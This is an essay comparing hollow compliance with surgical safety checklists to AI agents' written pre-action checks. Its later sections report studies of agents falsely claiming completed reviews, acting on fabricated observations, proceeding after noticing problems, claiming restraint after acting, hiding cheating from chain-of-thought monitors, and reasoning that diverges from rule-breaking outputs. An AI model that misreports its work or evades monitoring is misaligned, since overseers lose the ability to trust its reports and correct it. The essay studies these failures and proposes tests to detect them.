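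Both sides also compare the checklist to a drug, but they draw opposite lessons. Gawande likened the Ontario study to a drug trial in which nobody knew whether the patients had taken the drug. A doctor writing on KevinMD (2014) replied that checklists, like drugs, should be judged on "intention to use", which means counting everyone who was supposed to use one. Each is right about a different question. A health ministry deciding whether to make checklists compulsory needs to know the effect of requiring them, even if some staff tick the boxes without doing the checks. But a surgeon deciding whether to take the time-out seriously needs to know whether doing it properly helps. Ontario's result is fairly good evidence on the ministry's question, at least for the first six months, but poor evidence on the surgeon's.

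To test the hollow-use explanation, researchers would have to define real use before seeing any outcomes. Their measure could combine the share of items spoken, the share of staff who stop and listen, and the share of planted errors that someone challenges. Observers who didn't know how the patients fared would then score each hospital.

Nearly every hospital in rich countries already has a checklist, so researchers could not randomly withhold it. They could randomly choose which hospitals get help to use it better, and count every patient in both groups, including those whose teams skipped the checks. At Ontario's complication rate, a trial would need about 37,000 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% relative fall in complications. It would need more than that because patients at the same hospital tend to have similar results.

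The researchers should also state in advance which result would count against their view. If the help raised real use from 40% to 80% of operations and complications stayed the same, that would be strong evidence against the first premise. If complications fell, and fell most where use improved most, Leape's explanation of the Ontario results would be much more convincing. If real use didn't improve, the trial would provide little evidence about whether the checklist works, but a good deal about whether hospitals can fix hollow compliance.

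## What has made checklist use more complete and attentive

Several hospitals have persuaded surgical teams to complete much more of the checklist, some within months. There is less evidence that the teams became more attentive, and hardly any that they became better at catching errors.

### A laminated list and four rounds of changes

Brown and colleagues raised observed compliance at their Australian institution from 3.5% to 63%. They replaced the paper form with a reusable laminated one, ran an education and marketing campaign for all the professions involved, and coached selected staff. They adjusted the plan over four cycles in response to staff comments, and audited operations five times by direct observation. In surveys, staff said the new process was safer and fitted easily into their work.

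A laminated list is more like a pilot's checklist than a hospital form is. Catchpole describes an Airbus A319's single folded sheet, which holds 13 checklists with an average of seven tasks each. No task is longer than three words, and the sheet has no tick boxes or space for a signature. A crew can use it only to run the checks, whereas a paper form in a patient's notes also serves as evidence.

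The improvement is probably smaller than it looks. If one omission was enough to fail the whole checklist, as seems likely, the share of items that teams completed rose only from about 84% to 98%, though that is still a large reduction in omissions. The project had no comparison hospital and made several changes at once, so nobody can tell how much the lamination contributed. Having observers in the room may also have affected the results, and the 63% was measured at the end of the project, when the coaching was fresh.

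Cushley, Knight and colleagues (2021) report in *Writing's on the wall* that a redesigned checklist brought compliance at an English hospital trust to 91% at sign-in and 94% at time-out. A repeat audit in December 2018 found 99% and 100%. Both times, the auditors judged the whole team to be engaged in every operation. Cameras in North American hospitals showed only about three-quarters of staff pausing for the time-out, so the perfect engagement scores suggest that the auditors marked leniently or that staff were more attentive because they knew an auditor was there.

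In *Transforming team performance through reimplementation of the surgical safety checklist*, James Etheridge and colleagues describe redesigning and relaunching the checklist at two academic hospitals in Singapore. According to Physician's Weekly, they scored teamwork in 161 operations at the start and 91 at the end. Patient Safety Solutions' *Is Your Surgical Safety Checklist Working?* (2024) reports that nearly all teams were already using the checklist beforehand, but that every measure of how well they used it improved. A hospital that tracked only whether teams used the checklist would have missed both the initial problem and the improvement.

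Singapore General Hospital describes a similar starting point in its own account on the website HealthXchange. After a series of adverse events, the hospital investigated and found that staff didn't know the reasons for the checklist and sometimes just ticked boxes. The hospital says its reforms brought adverse events down to zero, but such events are rare enough that a period without any could be luck.

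### Live feedback from remote auditors

A randomised study at Long Island Jewish Medical Center in New York provides stronger evidence. The hospital's parent organisation had found near-perfect compliance in random audits inside its operating rooms, but serious errors that should never happen continued to occur. *Remote video auditing with real-time feedback in an academic surgical suite* (Overdyk, Dowling and Newman, 2016) tested whether cameras and immediate feedback would help.

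Cameras in 23 operating rooms sent blurred, silent video to auditors at the company Arrowsight, who checked each room every two minutes. To pass a phase of the checklist, the surgeon, the circulating nurse and the anaesthesia provider had to read from a yellow-backed list, take part without distraction and do the phase at the right point in the operation. They also had to spend at least 60 seconds on the time-out and at least 30 on each of the other phases.

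The researchers recorded pass rates for two months, retrained everyone, and then randomly assigned rooms to receive either live feedback or none for three months. Staff in the feedback rooms got phone messages such as "time out failed" or "team distracted", and corridor screens showed how each room was doing. A support team told staff when their room had failed so that they could repeat the check. For the last two months, every room received feedback.

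| Phase | Baseline | Rooms without feedback | Rooms with feedback | All rooms, final two months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-in | 25% | 40% | 64% | 91% |
| Time-out | 16% | 63% | 84% | 95% |
| Sign-out | 32% | 51% | 66% | 84% |

The abstract gives 77% for time-outs in the rooms without feedback, but the 63% in the body of the paper fits the reported odds ratio of 3.4 much better.

Live feedback therefore added about 22 percentage points to the time-out pass rate. The rooms without it gained 46 points over the baseline, presumably because staff had been retrained and knew that auditors were watching. Staff moved between the two groups of rooms and may have taken new habits with them, which would make the effect of feedback look smaller than it was. At sign-in, most of the gain appeared only in the rooms with feedback.

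Pass rates were highest in the final two months, but the feedback was still running, so the study can't show whether the habit would last without it. *Evolution of the digital operating room* describes a study of video feedback on hand hygiene with the same limitation. Hand hygiene rose from 10% to 81.6% and stayed high for 75 weeks, with feedback throughout.

Overdyk and colleagues acknowledge that a pass does not guarantee that the team addressed each item. Without sound, an auditor could not tell a discussion of blood loss from unrelated conversation if everyone faced the right way for a minute. Arrowsight also paid for the study. Its service cost $40 per room per day, or between about $10 and $19 per operation. One camera, installation and training cost roughly another $11,500 per room. The hospital kept the service, partly because feedback shortened the gap between scheduled operations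 by 14%.

### A new policy on debriefs

Al Abbas, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022), in *The Operating Room Black Box*, used recordings that included sound to study 3,879 planned operations at an American referral centre between August 2020 and February 2022. They compared the nine months before a change in hospital policy with the nine months after.

After the change, teams held a debrief, or sign-out, in 85% of operations and covered 71% of its items, compared with 81% and 66% overall. If the overall figures are averages for the whole 18 months, and the two halves had similar numbers of operations, the figures before the change were about 77% and 61%. That would be a useful gain of eight to ten points, though there was no comparison group.

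The engagement result is unusable. The paper reports that debrief engagement improved to 88%, but also gives an overall figure of 98%. For both to be right, engagement before the change would have had to be about 108%.

### Paper, screen or neither

The Belgian teams completed fewer time-out items with an electronic list than with paper, but Turley and Brindle stress that the raters found no significant difference in communication, attitude or engagement. Both had worried that people would talk to the computer instead of each other. They also cite research in which communication improved after a hospital introduced electronic checklists.

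The format wasn't randomly assigned, so differences between surgeons or unfamiliarity with the new system could explain the lower completion. Finding no significant difference in a sample this size also doesn't prove that teamwork was equally good.

Electronic checklists also vary widely, from a list that one nurse ticks on a screen, as in Copenhagen, to the interactive time-out at the hospital with the ten safety stops. Patient Safety Solutions describes an electronic time-out display at Vanderbilt, an American university hospital, as well accepted and lasting, though wrong operations are too rare to tell whether it has prevented any. Who can see the list during the check may matter more than whether it is on paper.

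New Zealand's national programme uses neither format. In *Improving surgical teamwork and communication* (2021), the Health Quality & Safety Commission tells hospitals to complete a "paperless" checklist, with a briefing before the day's operations and a debriefing after them. Without a form, nobody can tick a box falsely, but a hospital has to send observers to find out whether teams do the check.

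### Better measures and how they could fail

CheckPOINT scores engagement separately from adherence, communication and attitude, so it can reveal when a team isn't listening. Its developers tested it on videos of simulated operations and then in real ones, and found that observers needed little training and mostly agreed with one another. When Rennie and colleagues used it in Belgium, engagement scored significantly lower than the other three. *Refining Successful Implementation Strategies for the Surgical Safety Checklist in High-Income Contexts* (2024) draws on 2,032 survey responses and 51 interviews with staff in five countries, who felt that auditing engagement led to more meaningful use than auditing completion.

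People can act engaged. New Zealand's auditors score engagement on a seven-point scale, and the Health Quality & Safety Commission's *Safe Surgery NZ Observational Auditing Training Tool* describes the behaviour that earns a high score. At sign-in, everybody must stop other activities, and the surgeon, if present, must show at least "supportive body language". Such descriptions help auditors to agree, but staff can also learn from them how to look attentive. If managers set a target for the score, teams may learn to stand still and nod, and auditors who work alongside them may be reluctant to give a low score.

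Continuous video covers far more operations than visiting observers can, and staff may get used to a constant camera. The near-perfect record at Long Island Jewish before it installed cameras suggests that observers' visits can badly overstate compliance, although the video standard was also stricter.

Video auditing still misses some checklist use. Møller and colleagues needed written consent from patients and staff, and the system was off whenever someone refused, so the teams most hostile to scrutiny may not appear in such data. At the time, the system recorded only between 7 a.m. and 5 p.m., which excluded the night shifts, when checklist use is often worst. Video auditing also becomes hollow if staff learn exactly what the reviewers score, or if the hospital stores thousands of hours of footage that nobody reviews.

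Planted errors, as in the Mainz study, come closest to measuring whether a check works, because a team can't pass just by looking attentive. No hospital seems to use them as a routine audit. One obstacle is the small number of errors a hospital could plant each month. If it planted 20 and its teams caught 54% of them, the true rate could plausibly be from 32% to 76%. With 100 errors the range would still be 44% to 64%, so monthly results would mostly reflect chance.

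If planted errors became routine, staff would also know to expect them. They might listen more carefully every time, or they might learn to spot the test. A surgeon who wants a good result could plant only obvious errors, such as the wrong sex, which the Mainz teams caught far more often than a wrong age. An independent person should therefore choose the errors, vary them and keep the results out of individual appraisals. Before the operation begins, somebody must also correct any error the team missed.

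### Objections to being filmed

Some staff have strongly resisted cameras. MIT Technology Review's *This AI-powered “black box” could make surgery safer* (2024) reports that the system has alarmed some surgeons and led to sabotage. Becker's Hospital Review's *Why nearly 40 hospitals use AI black boxes for surgeries* says that some employees fear legal action or retaliation at work, while others think there is too little evidence that the systems help.

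*Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, a French survey with 831 respondents, found that 80.7% of professionals saw a benefit for education and 77.8% had concerns about privacy. If both figures cover the same people, more than half held both views. *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program* reports that patients and administrators at the Ottawa Hospital were positive overall. Clinicians ranged from enthusiastic to threatened, perhaps because the footage exposes their work.

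Hospitals can address some of these concerns with encryption, anonymous footage and a promise not to use recordings to punish staff. On Long Island, the auditors saw blurred figures, rated teams instead of individuals and deleted the video after each audit. The researchers credit these rules with winning over union and non-union staff.

*Enhancing surgical performance in cardiothoracic surgery with innovations from computer vision* argues that video usually supports the clinician in lawsuits. This is reassuring on average, but not to a surgeon whose video shows a mistake. The same review notes that Canadian staff worried more about litigation and data security than Danish staff did, so a policy that satisfies people in one country may not in another.

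Recording sound is the hardest issue, because the checklist is spoken. In *Current perspectives on video and audio recording inside the surgical operating room*, 58.5% of respondents said they would be unlikely to behave differently if filmed without sound, but only 34.2% said so if sound was included. A hospital that records only video will get consent more easily, but it won't know which items the team said. If it also records sound, people may watch their words, and some may hesitate to voice a doubt that a lawyer could later replay. *Ethics in the operating room* also notes a concern that being watched adds stress and could make surgeons perform worse.

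### What the successful programmes share

In every case with a measured improvement, somebody watched teams do the check instead of counting forms. Observation alone isn't enough, though. Auditors also watched teams at the teaching hospital where sign-outs became much more common, but staff there still rarely said the steps aloud. Most of the more successful hospitals also changed the list or how teams used it, and several explained its purpose. Staff surveyed in five countries recommended similar measures, including respected advocates from surgery, anaesthesia and nursing, and shared responsibility for leading the checklist.

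In *Relationship between operating room teamwork, contextual factors, and safety checklist* (2016), trained observers found that teams used the checklist as intended in 3% of cases. Teams completed more of it when the surgeon believed in it and when leadership and communication were good. Good teams may do everything better, so this doesn't prove that persuading a surgeon to believe in the checklist would change how the rest of the team uses it.

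Of these hospitals, only Long Island has tested a single component, live feedback, in a randomized trial. Nobody has tested lamination, coaching or redesign this way. In *A quality improvement initiative using peer audit and feedback to improve compliance*, Fridrich, Imhof and colleagues (2022) studied a cheaper alternative in which colleagues observe one another and comment immediately, but their aim was to see whether hospitals could carry it out and staff would accept it. Removing low-value checks might free time for the important ones, though that is also untested. The second briefing in Switzerland suggests that adding a step need not do harm if it is run well.

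A hospital that already has live feedback could test fairly cheaply whether the habit lasts without it. The hospital would turn off the feedback in a randomly chosen half of its rooms and keep recording in all of them. Planting the same kinds of errors in both halves would show whether teams with better scores also notice more. None of these programmes reported such a test, so a rise from 16% to 95% in passed time-outs could mean that patients are much safer or that teams have become much better at passing audits.

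## Whether an AI agent's written check decides its action

When an AI agent has to write out a check before it acts, the log shows what the agent wrote but not whether the check influenced its action.

The hospital findings suggest a prediction about such agents:

1. Where people inspect the record of a check, the record and the check come apart.
2. Required pre-action reasoning produces a record of a check.
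3. Training and monitoring reward the look of that record.

If all three premises are true, agents will write complete, fluent checks that do not decide what they do.

The claim that records don't match the checks people carry out is based on hospital data, which support a weaker version of it. Records overstated what teams did in Copenhagen, Belgium and Australia, but teams in Basel carried out nearly every time-out item, so a large gap isn't inevitable. The evidence that inspection causes the gap is mostly what staff say about their managers. It is true by definition that required reasoning leaves a record. The claim about training and monitoring is an assumption that no hospital study can support.

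### Agents that report more than they read

Comparing an agent's final report with the log of its tool calls is the closest equivalent to comparing a hospital's forms with video. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for 12 models in 1,140 runs. Each agent had to review a set of files, such as the code of a billing service or a collection of mathematical proofs, and report how it had done the review. The files were short enough for every model to read them all. The researchers gave an agent credit for a file if even one line unique to that file appeared in its tool results.

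Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 774 runs (68%). They falsely reported a complete review in 409 of those runs, did not mention the gap in another 213, and disclosed it in only 152.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. The table shows how many of them the agents failed to report.

| Files and report | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Agent opened every file | 32% |
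| Agent missed files and did not mention it | 42% |
| Agent missed files and claimed a complete review | 58% |
| Agent missed files and admitted it | 77% |

The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects, but their reports at least warned the reader to look further. The half-empty sign-in records in Copenhagen were more useful than the full ones for the same reason.

Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the 68% figure is not an estimate for everyday work. The results show that an agent's record can be badly wrong. Because a final report is written after the work is finished, they can't show whether a check written before an action affects that action.

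### When the writing is part of the work

A model's written reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the model's action, but reading it is not enough to tell whether it does. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) examined the internal workings of five models and found that their written reasoning mostly engaged the same concepts as their direct answers, but some of the concepts that drove an answer never appeared in the text. Researchers therefore test faithfulness by changing something and seeing whether the answer changes.

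Writing can help a language model work something out, whereas ticking a box never does this for a nurse. The model generates text piece by piece, and each piece becomes part of the input for the next. When it writes out a long calculation, it can use the early lines to produce the later ones. If an agent's check works like this, the writing is part of the checking, so the comparison with hospital checklists fails.

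Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested how much models depend on their own text. They took a model's correct step-by-step answers, changed one step (a 2 to a 7, for example), deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The table shows how often Gemma-2-9B, a small model, followed the planted error to a wrong answer.

| Task | Normal accuracy | Followed the planted error |
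|---|---|---|
| School maths | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The type of error doesn't explain the difference. The school maths errors were wrong numbers and the others were false statements, but wrong numbers planted in harder arithmetic problems led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time. A model trained specifically for reasoning followed fewer errors, and its results differed less between easy and hard tasks.

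A model that avoids the wrong answer may have detected and corrected the error, which would mean it was using its text. But under the researchers' main classification, Gemma openly corrected the error in only 1.6% of the school maths cases. It nearly always continued as if the altered step weren't there.

The objection is therefore strongest for problems that a model can't solve without writing. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier research that is consistent with this, and a finding that models may keep producing reasoning long after they have settled on an answer. Confirming that a backup exists takes one command and very little reasoning, so a sentence that reports the result is probably more like the school maths than the hard puzzles.

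A written check that does influence an agent's next action can also do harm. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that was booking flights and did not take the web page snapshot it needed. It wrote "Perfect! I can see the reservation details page" anyway, then entered two flights in a real calendar as confirmed, although the booking was incomplete. The agent acted on its own false record, whereas a nurse who ticks a skipped item rarely relies on the tick afterwards.

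### What training rewards

A nurse may tick a skipped item out of worry about a manager or a court. A language model has no job or licence to lose, so it lacks the usual motive for defensive documentation, but training might produce the same behaviour without a motive. In reinforcement learning, developers score a model's attempts at tasks and adjust the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the scorer cannot tell finished work from a convincing claim that it is finished, training will favour the claim, because it takes less effort.

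Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation for the false reports but did not test it. They note that OpenAI blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then rewarded models during training for admitting failure. Its later GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews.

Training can make a model's behaviour diverge from its reasoning even if nobody scores the reasoning. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained three models on tasks where the scoring contradicted the instructions. In one task, the prompt set a word limit, but the scoring rewarded answers that exceeded it. The models kept reasoning about how to stay within the limit while writing answers up to three times the permitted length. Across all the tasks, a second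 model that read the instructions and the reasoning flagged only 18% of the runs in which the trained model had broken the rules.

That monitor did not see the answers. If it had, it could have counted the words. A company has the same handicap if it reads only an agent's written checks and doesn't look at the agent's actions. Yan and Hewitt's experiment also suggests that the third premise is stronger than the prediction needs, since fluent but irrelevant reasoning appeared without any reward for how it looked. They improved the monitor's performance by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure, by describing in the training prompts what the scoring seemed to favour.

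Scoring a model's reasoning during training can make that reasoning almost useless to a monitor. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) started with a small model that they had trained to pass visible programming tests while hiding its cheating. It cheated in 86% of its attempts, and a monitor that read its reasoning caught 1.4% of the cheating. The researchers then rewarded reasoning that made the model's output easier to predict. Cheating fell to 27% of attempts, and the monitor caught 37% of it while falsely flagging 4% of the other attempts.

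AI companies generally try not to score a model's reasoning during training, but some have done it by accident. OpenAI disclosed that graders had seen the reasoning of several released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear sign that this had made misbehaviour harder to detect from the reasoning, but it expects that strong enough training pressure on the reasoning would do so. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis and added that Anthropic had made the same mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

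Some pressure on the text appears fairly harmless. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) found that training three models to reason more briefly mostly reduced faithfulness but largely preserved monitorability. In *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, OpenAI reports that reading a model's reasoning can reveal far more misbehaviour than watching its actions and outputs alone. Written checks can therefore be worth reading even if incomplete. The assumption about training is plausible and sometimes true, but outsiders mostly don't know how strongly it applies to any particular agent.

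### Paying to look

Looking something up can use up an AI agent's time, money or points. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) tested how four models respond when checking carries a penalty. Each model had to decide whether to deploy a system in a field such as healthcare or cybersecurity, and could inspect safety evidence first. A successful deployment earned 100 points, a failure after launch lost 150, and cancelling scored zero. The 900 scenarios varied the penalty for inspecting, the probability and severity of a problem, and the way the prompt presented the evidence.

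| Model | Inspected, main scenarios | Inspected, free evidence | Inspected, 60-point cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | 100% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 100% | 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 100% | 33% |
| o3 | 48% | 100% | 18% |

The last two columns come from a separate experiment on 50 scenarios. There is a fall for every model, but it is probably larger than it would be in other scenarios, because Tafveez chose some of these 50 where models had tended to skip the evidence.

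Skipping a check that deducts many points can be sensible. If every problem would cause a failure, inspection saves on average 150 points multiplied by the probability of a problem, which is 15 points at 10% and 105 points at 70%. A model that maximised its score would skip a 60-point check at 10% and run it at 70%.

This kind of calculation dominated at least 92% of the models' explanations for inspecting, according to an automated classifier that tended to favour that label. Yet raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased inspection by at most 21 percentage points. Severity mattered much more. For example, o3 inspected in 15% of scenarios with negligible problems and 89% of those with severe ones.

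Tafveez then changed one feature at a time in scenarios where a model had skipped the evidence, and found that the models' explanations were a poor guide to what drove their decisions. When the prompt named a report to search for, instead of loose background records, the models reversed 48% to 80% of these decisions, but their new explanations mentioned the change in only 20% to 68% of cases. When the probability was increased, Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the increase more than 90% of the time but changed its decision in 30% of cases.

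The agents did much better after inspecting. When they found a problem serious enough to require a halt, they halted in 88% to 100% of cases. A check that an agent actually carried out therefore usually decided its action, at least in a short exercise where halting was one of three options.

### Seeing the problem and going ahead

Agents are less reliable when they have to recognise for themselves that they should stop. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair were nearly identical, but one contained a reason not to proceed, such as contradictory instructions or conflicting records. To pass, an agent had to do the sound task and either refuse the other or ask for clarification, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero.

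The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 59.5% of the pairs. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the sound tasks correctly and 59.1% of those they should have declined. They were hardly more likely to refuse a task that would change something, such as one that involved sending an email or deleting a file, than a request for information. The models date from May 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

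Some agents failed because they acted too early. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. Others noticed a problem and carried on. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a verification tool was missing, then made a $500 transfer without authorisation. In 74% of the failures where the reason to stop emerged only during the task, the agent had already seen that reason in a tool result.

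In 2.6% of the runs that called for restraint, the agent took the action and then told the user it had held back. This is rare, but a reader of the log who trusted that account would believe the safeguard had worked.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes similar behaviour in 95 failed runs, nearly all by teams of agents. In 68 of them, the log contained evidence against the error before its effects became visible. Agents acted on the evidence in seven runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it but continued unchanged. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. A language model classified the runs. Because the sample contains no successes, the study can't show how often agents make good use of contrary evidence.

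### An audit that improves the reasoning

A developer could have the agent audit its own reasoning before committing to an answer. Yuan, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose one way to do this, called SAVER, in *Verify Before You Commit*. The model first writes four lines of reasoning, each from a different perspective, and the system picks two that differ in structure. The system then searches those two for six kinds of fault, including circular arguments and unjustified inferences, and rewrites only the faulty steps. It repeats the audit up to ten times.

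On questions that require combining facts from several sources, a small model's reasoning had no detected faults 24.9% of the time with step-by-step prompting alone and 81.4% of the time with SAVER. The share of exactly correct answers rose from 38.3% to 43.7%.

The repair step doesn't seem to explain why the answers improved. When Yuan and colleagues switched off only that step, the share of fault-free reasoning fell to 33.7%, but 44.0% of the answers were still correct. Repair made the reasoning look much better but barely changed the answers' accuracy, which is close to what we would expect from the hospital comparison.

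There are reasons to be careful with this result. The same auditing procedure repaired and scored the reasoning, so the true improvement may be smaller than measured. The models were small and answered questions instead of taking actions. An agent that stores its conclusions and uses them later might also benefit from sounder reasoning, even if its first answer would have been the same.

### A program that can refuse

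In *PRIME*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) compared giving an agent information with restricting what it could report. Their 480 tasks used public records on software vulnerabilities, clinical trials, drug recalls and company finances. For example, an agent might have to decide whether a vulnerability report was ready for investigation. Each conclusion required a particular combination of checks, though for some conclusions an alternative combination was also accepted.

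One agent saw all the accepted combinations and a running ledger of its own results. In 26.7% of the tasks, it still reported conclusions that the records did not justify. In 67 cases, the ledger already showed a failed check in every combination accepted for the conclusion.

A basic agent without this information had a lower rate of unjustified conclusions (13.0%), but it also had fewer chances to be wrong. It gave a conclusion in only 59% of the tasks that supported one, compared with 99% for the informed agent. The lower rate therefore doesn't mean that the information made agents less careful. The informed agent reported a conclusion without completing the necessary checks in 28% of tasks, compared with 57% for the basic agent.

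Khosravi and Huo then put a separate program between the agent and the user. The program fixed the requirements before any checking began, recorded each result and rejected any conclusion the results did not support.

| Arrangement | Unjustified conclusions | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with requirements and ledger | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| Program refuses unsupported conclusions | 0% | 30.1 |
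| Program also suggests the next check | 0% | 45.5 |
| Program also runs the remaining checks | 0% | 59.2 |

Stronger conclusions score higher if the records support them, and the highest possible score was 59.2. Refusal alone lowered the score because agents often settled for a weak conclusion when one more check would have justified a stronger one.

The design guaranteed the zero, because the program applied the same rules that the researchers used for scoring and its checks could not be wrong. When a language model had to judge written evidence instead, unjustified conclusions appeared in 4.6% of tasks, about the same as the 4.2% without the program. Requiring a second judgement that agreed with the first cut this to 0.8%. A gate of this kind is reliable only if the results it accepts are correct. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) reports a fault in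 which software could count a cancelled code review as completed.

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-32B, an older model, though two other models also reported unjustified conclusions in 18% and 19% of tasks. With the program in place, nobody has to decide whether the agent's reasoning is faithful before trusting the result, because the agent's text is no longer used to authorise anything.

### An agent writes "backup verified"

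None of these experiments required a written check before an action and then tested whether the action depended on it. In a hypothetical example of such a check, a company asks an agent to free up storage by deleting an old customer database. Its rules require the agent to first confirm in writing that a usable backup exists. The agent writes "backup verified" and deletes the database.

Those words in the log record the check, but the agent performed it only if it ran a command that could have shown whether the backup was usable. Listing the file names would be a weak check, and restoring the backup to a spare server a strong one. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) has a scoring rule that would catch the worst case, classing an output as fabricated if the agent claims a result when no tool call ran.

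Attention is harder to define for software because there is no gaze to track. A practical substitute is to test whether the agent's text depends on what the command returned. If the command returns "file not found" and the agent still writes "backup verified", it performed the check without attending to the result.

The check for a backup could affect whether the agent deleted the database only if the agent waited for the result before sending the delete command, and would not have sent it if the backup was missing.

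An AI agent's note "Backup verified" is hollow if the agent skipped the check, ignored the result, or could not have acted differently because of it, even if an automatic job happened to make a good backup overnight.

### Planting a missing backup

A planted-error test would run the agent many times on copies of the system. Half the copies would have a good backup and half would not, but they would otherwise be identical, as in the AgentAbstain pairs. The backup faults should vary in how hard they are to notice, since the Mainz surgical teams caught obvious errors more often than subtle ones. Some copies might have no backup file, while others have an empty file, a backup of a different database or one that fails to restore.

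The testers would record whether the agent ran a suitable command, what it wrote and whether it deleted the database. The table gives the main possibilities when the backup is missing.

| Ran a check | Wrote | Deleted | What it would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | "Backup verified" | Yes | The agent recorded a check it never performed |
| Yes | "Backup verified" | Yes | The result of the check did not affect the text |
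| Yes | "No backup found" | Yes | The result affected the text but did not stop the action |
| Yes | "No backup found" | No | The check may have worked |
| No | "Cannot verify backup" | No | The agent was cautious but did not check |

Interpreting the last two rows requires the runs with a good backup. If an agent spares the database in 95% of the runs with a missing backup and 90% of the runs with a good one, the state of the backup changed the rate by only five percentage points. The agent is mostly refusing to do its job, though it would look safe from the missing-backup runs alone.

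Testers can repeat this test far more easily than surgeons can plant errors in operations, and without hurting anyone. If the agent never deletes the database in 300 runs with a missing backup, its true failure rate under those conditions is probably below 1%. The rate might be higher in real use if the agent can tell when it is being tested and behaves more carefully then.

To measure the effect of the writing requirement, researchers should drop the instruction to write anything in half the runs but keep the rule against deleting without a backup. Suppose the agent wrongly deletes the database in 40% of runs without the written check and 10% with it. The requirement would clearly be useful, though it might work by prompting the agent to look for the backup, and the command log would show whether the agent looked. If the rate were 40% in both groups, the requirement would add text without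 reducing wrong deletions.

A further experiment could test whether the agent's written check affects whether it goes ahead with the deletion. The testers would pause the agent just before the deletion, edit its log and let it continue. They would combine each command result (backup found or not found) with each of three texts: "backup verified", "no backup found" and neutral filler. The filler is necessary because merely disrupting the format of the reasoning changes some decisions, as *Why2Speak* (2026) found with models that can decline to act.

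If the agent's deletions depend on the command result regardless of what it writes, the written check has no effect on the action, but the database is fairly safe. The company has more to worry about if the deletions depend on the written check regardless of the command result, because a false "backup verified" is then enough for the agent to destroy the data. A written check that decides the action is useful only if it reflects the actual state of the backup.

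The company could avoid relying on the sentence by having a separate program block the deletion until a test restore succeeds. It should test that program too, preferably with an empty backup file, because a program that checks only for the right file name would still allow the deletion.

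## Many checks at once: AI agents and the people who approve their actions

A company that requires its AI agent to confirm that a backup exists before deleting a database will probably add more rules after its next accident. If checklist fatigue applies to AI, each check will be done less carefully as more are added. The hospital evidence for this is thin, since adding a second briefing did not make the time-out worse in three Swiss hospitals. For AI, the question has two parts, because agents carry out some checks themselves and people approve or reject the agents' actions.

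### What could replace fatigue in a machine

An AI agent does not get tired, because a language model starts every task in the same state unless it carries notes over. But extra checks could still make it less reliable within a single task. It might lose track of some instructions when there are many, or face rules that contradict one another. It might also write "backup verified" mainly because that phrase often followed similar text in its training data.

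Researchers have mostly measured the first possibility. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models a topic to write about and one to 12 rules, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. A program checked whether the models followed each rule. On average, they followed a rule about 71% of the time when it was the only one and 41% of the time when there were eight. They followed all eight in 5.7% of attempts.

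Part of the difficulty of following every rule is arithmetic. A model that follows each rule 95% of the time, however many there are, will follow all of eight rules only 66% of the time. The fatigue prediction is about the success rate for each individual rule, which fell from 71% to 41% as rules were added. Vasileva's averages fit the formula 72% × 0.922^(*k* − 1), where *k* is the number of rules, so each added rule lowers the success rate for every rule by about 8%. For Claude 4.7 Opus, the loss per added rule was only about 2%. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025), which tested up to ten instructions, found that success on each one stayed fairly steady while success on all of them together fell.

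With longer lists, models obey every rule much less often than the compounding of separate failures would predict. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) asked five models for a short essay that obeyed between 10 and 160 rules. The table shows how often two of the models obeyed every rule. The "expected" columns show how often they would have done so if each rule had stayed as reliable as it was in a list of ten and failures had been unrelated.

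| Rules | Claude Sonnet 5 | Expected | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | – | 92% | – |
| 20 | 75% | 88% | 83% | 84% |
| 40 | 24% | 77% | 31% | 71% |
| 80 | 0% | 60% | 2% | 51% |

The rules Eliav added were easier on average than the first ten, so harder rules don't explain the collapse. But the essay became harder to write, because it had to include or avoid dozens of particular words within a set length. Presenting the rules as a list, a table or prose did not prevent the collapse in any model.

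Like surgical teams, AI models mostly fail by leaving things out. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an earlier test in which the best of 20 models followed 68% of 500 instructions, and most of the errors were omissions. In another test, using instructions from real agent applications, the best model fully obeyed fewer than 30%.

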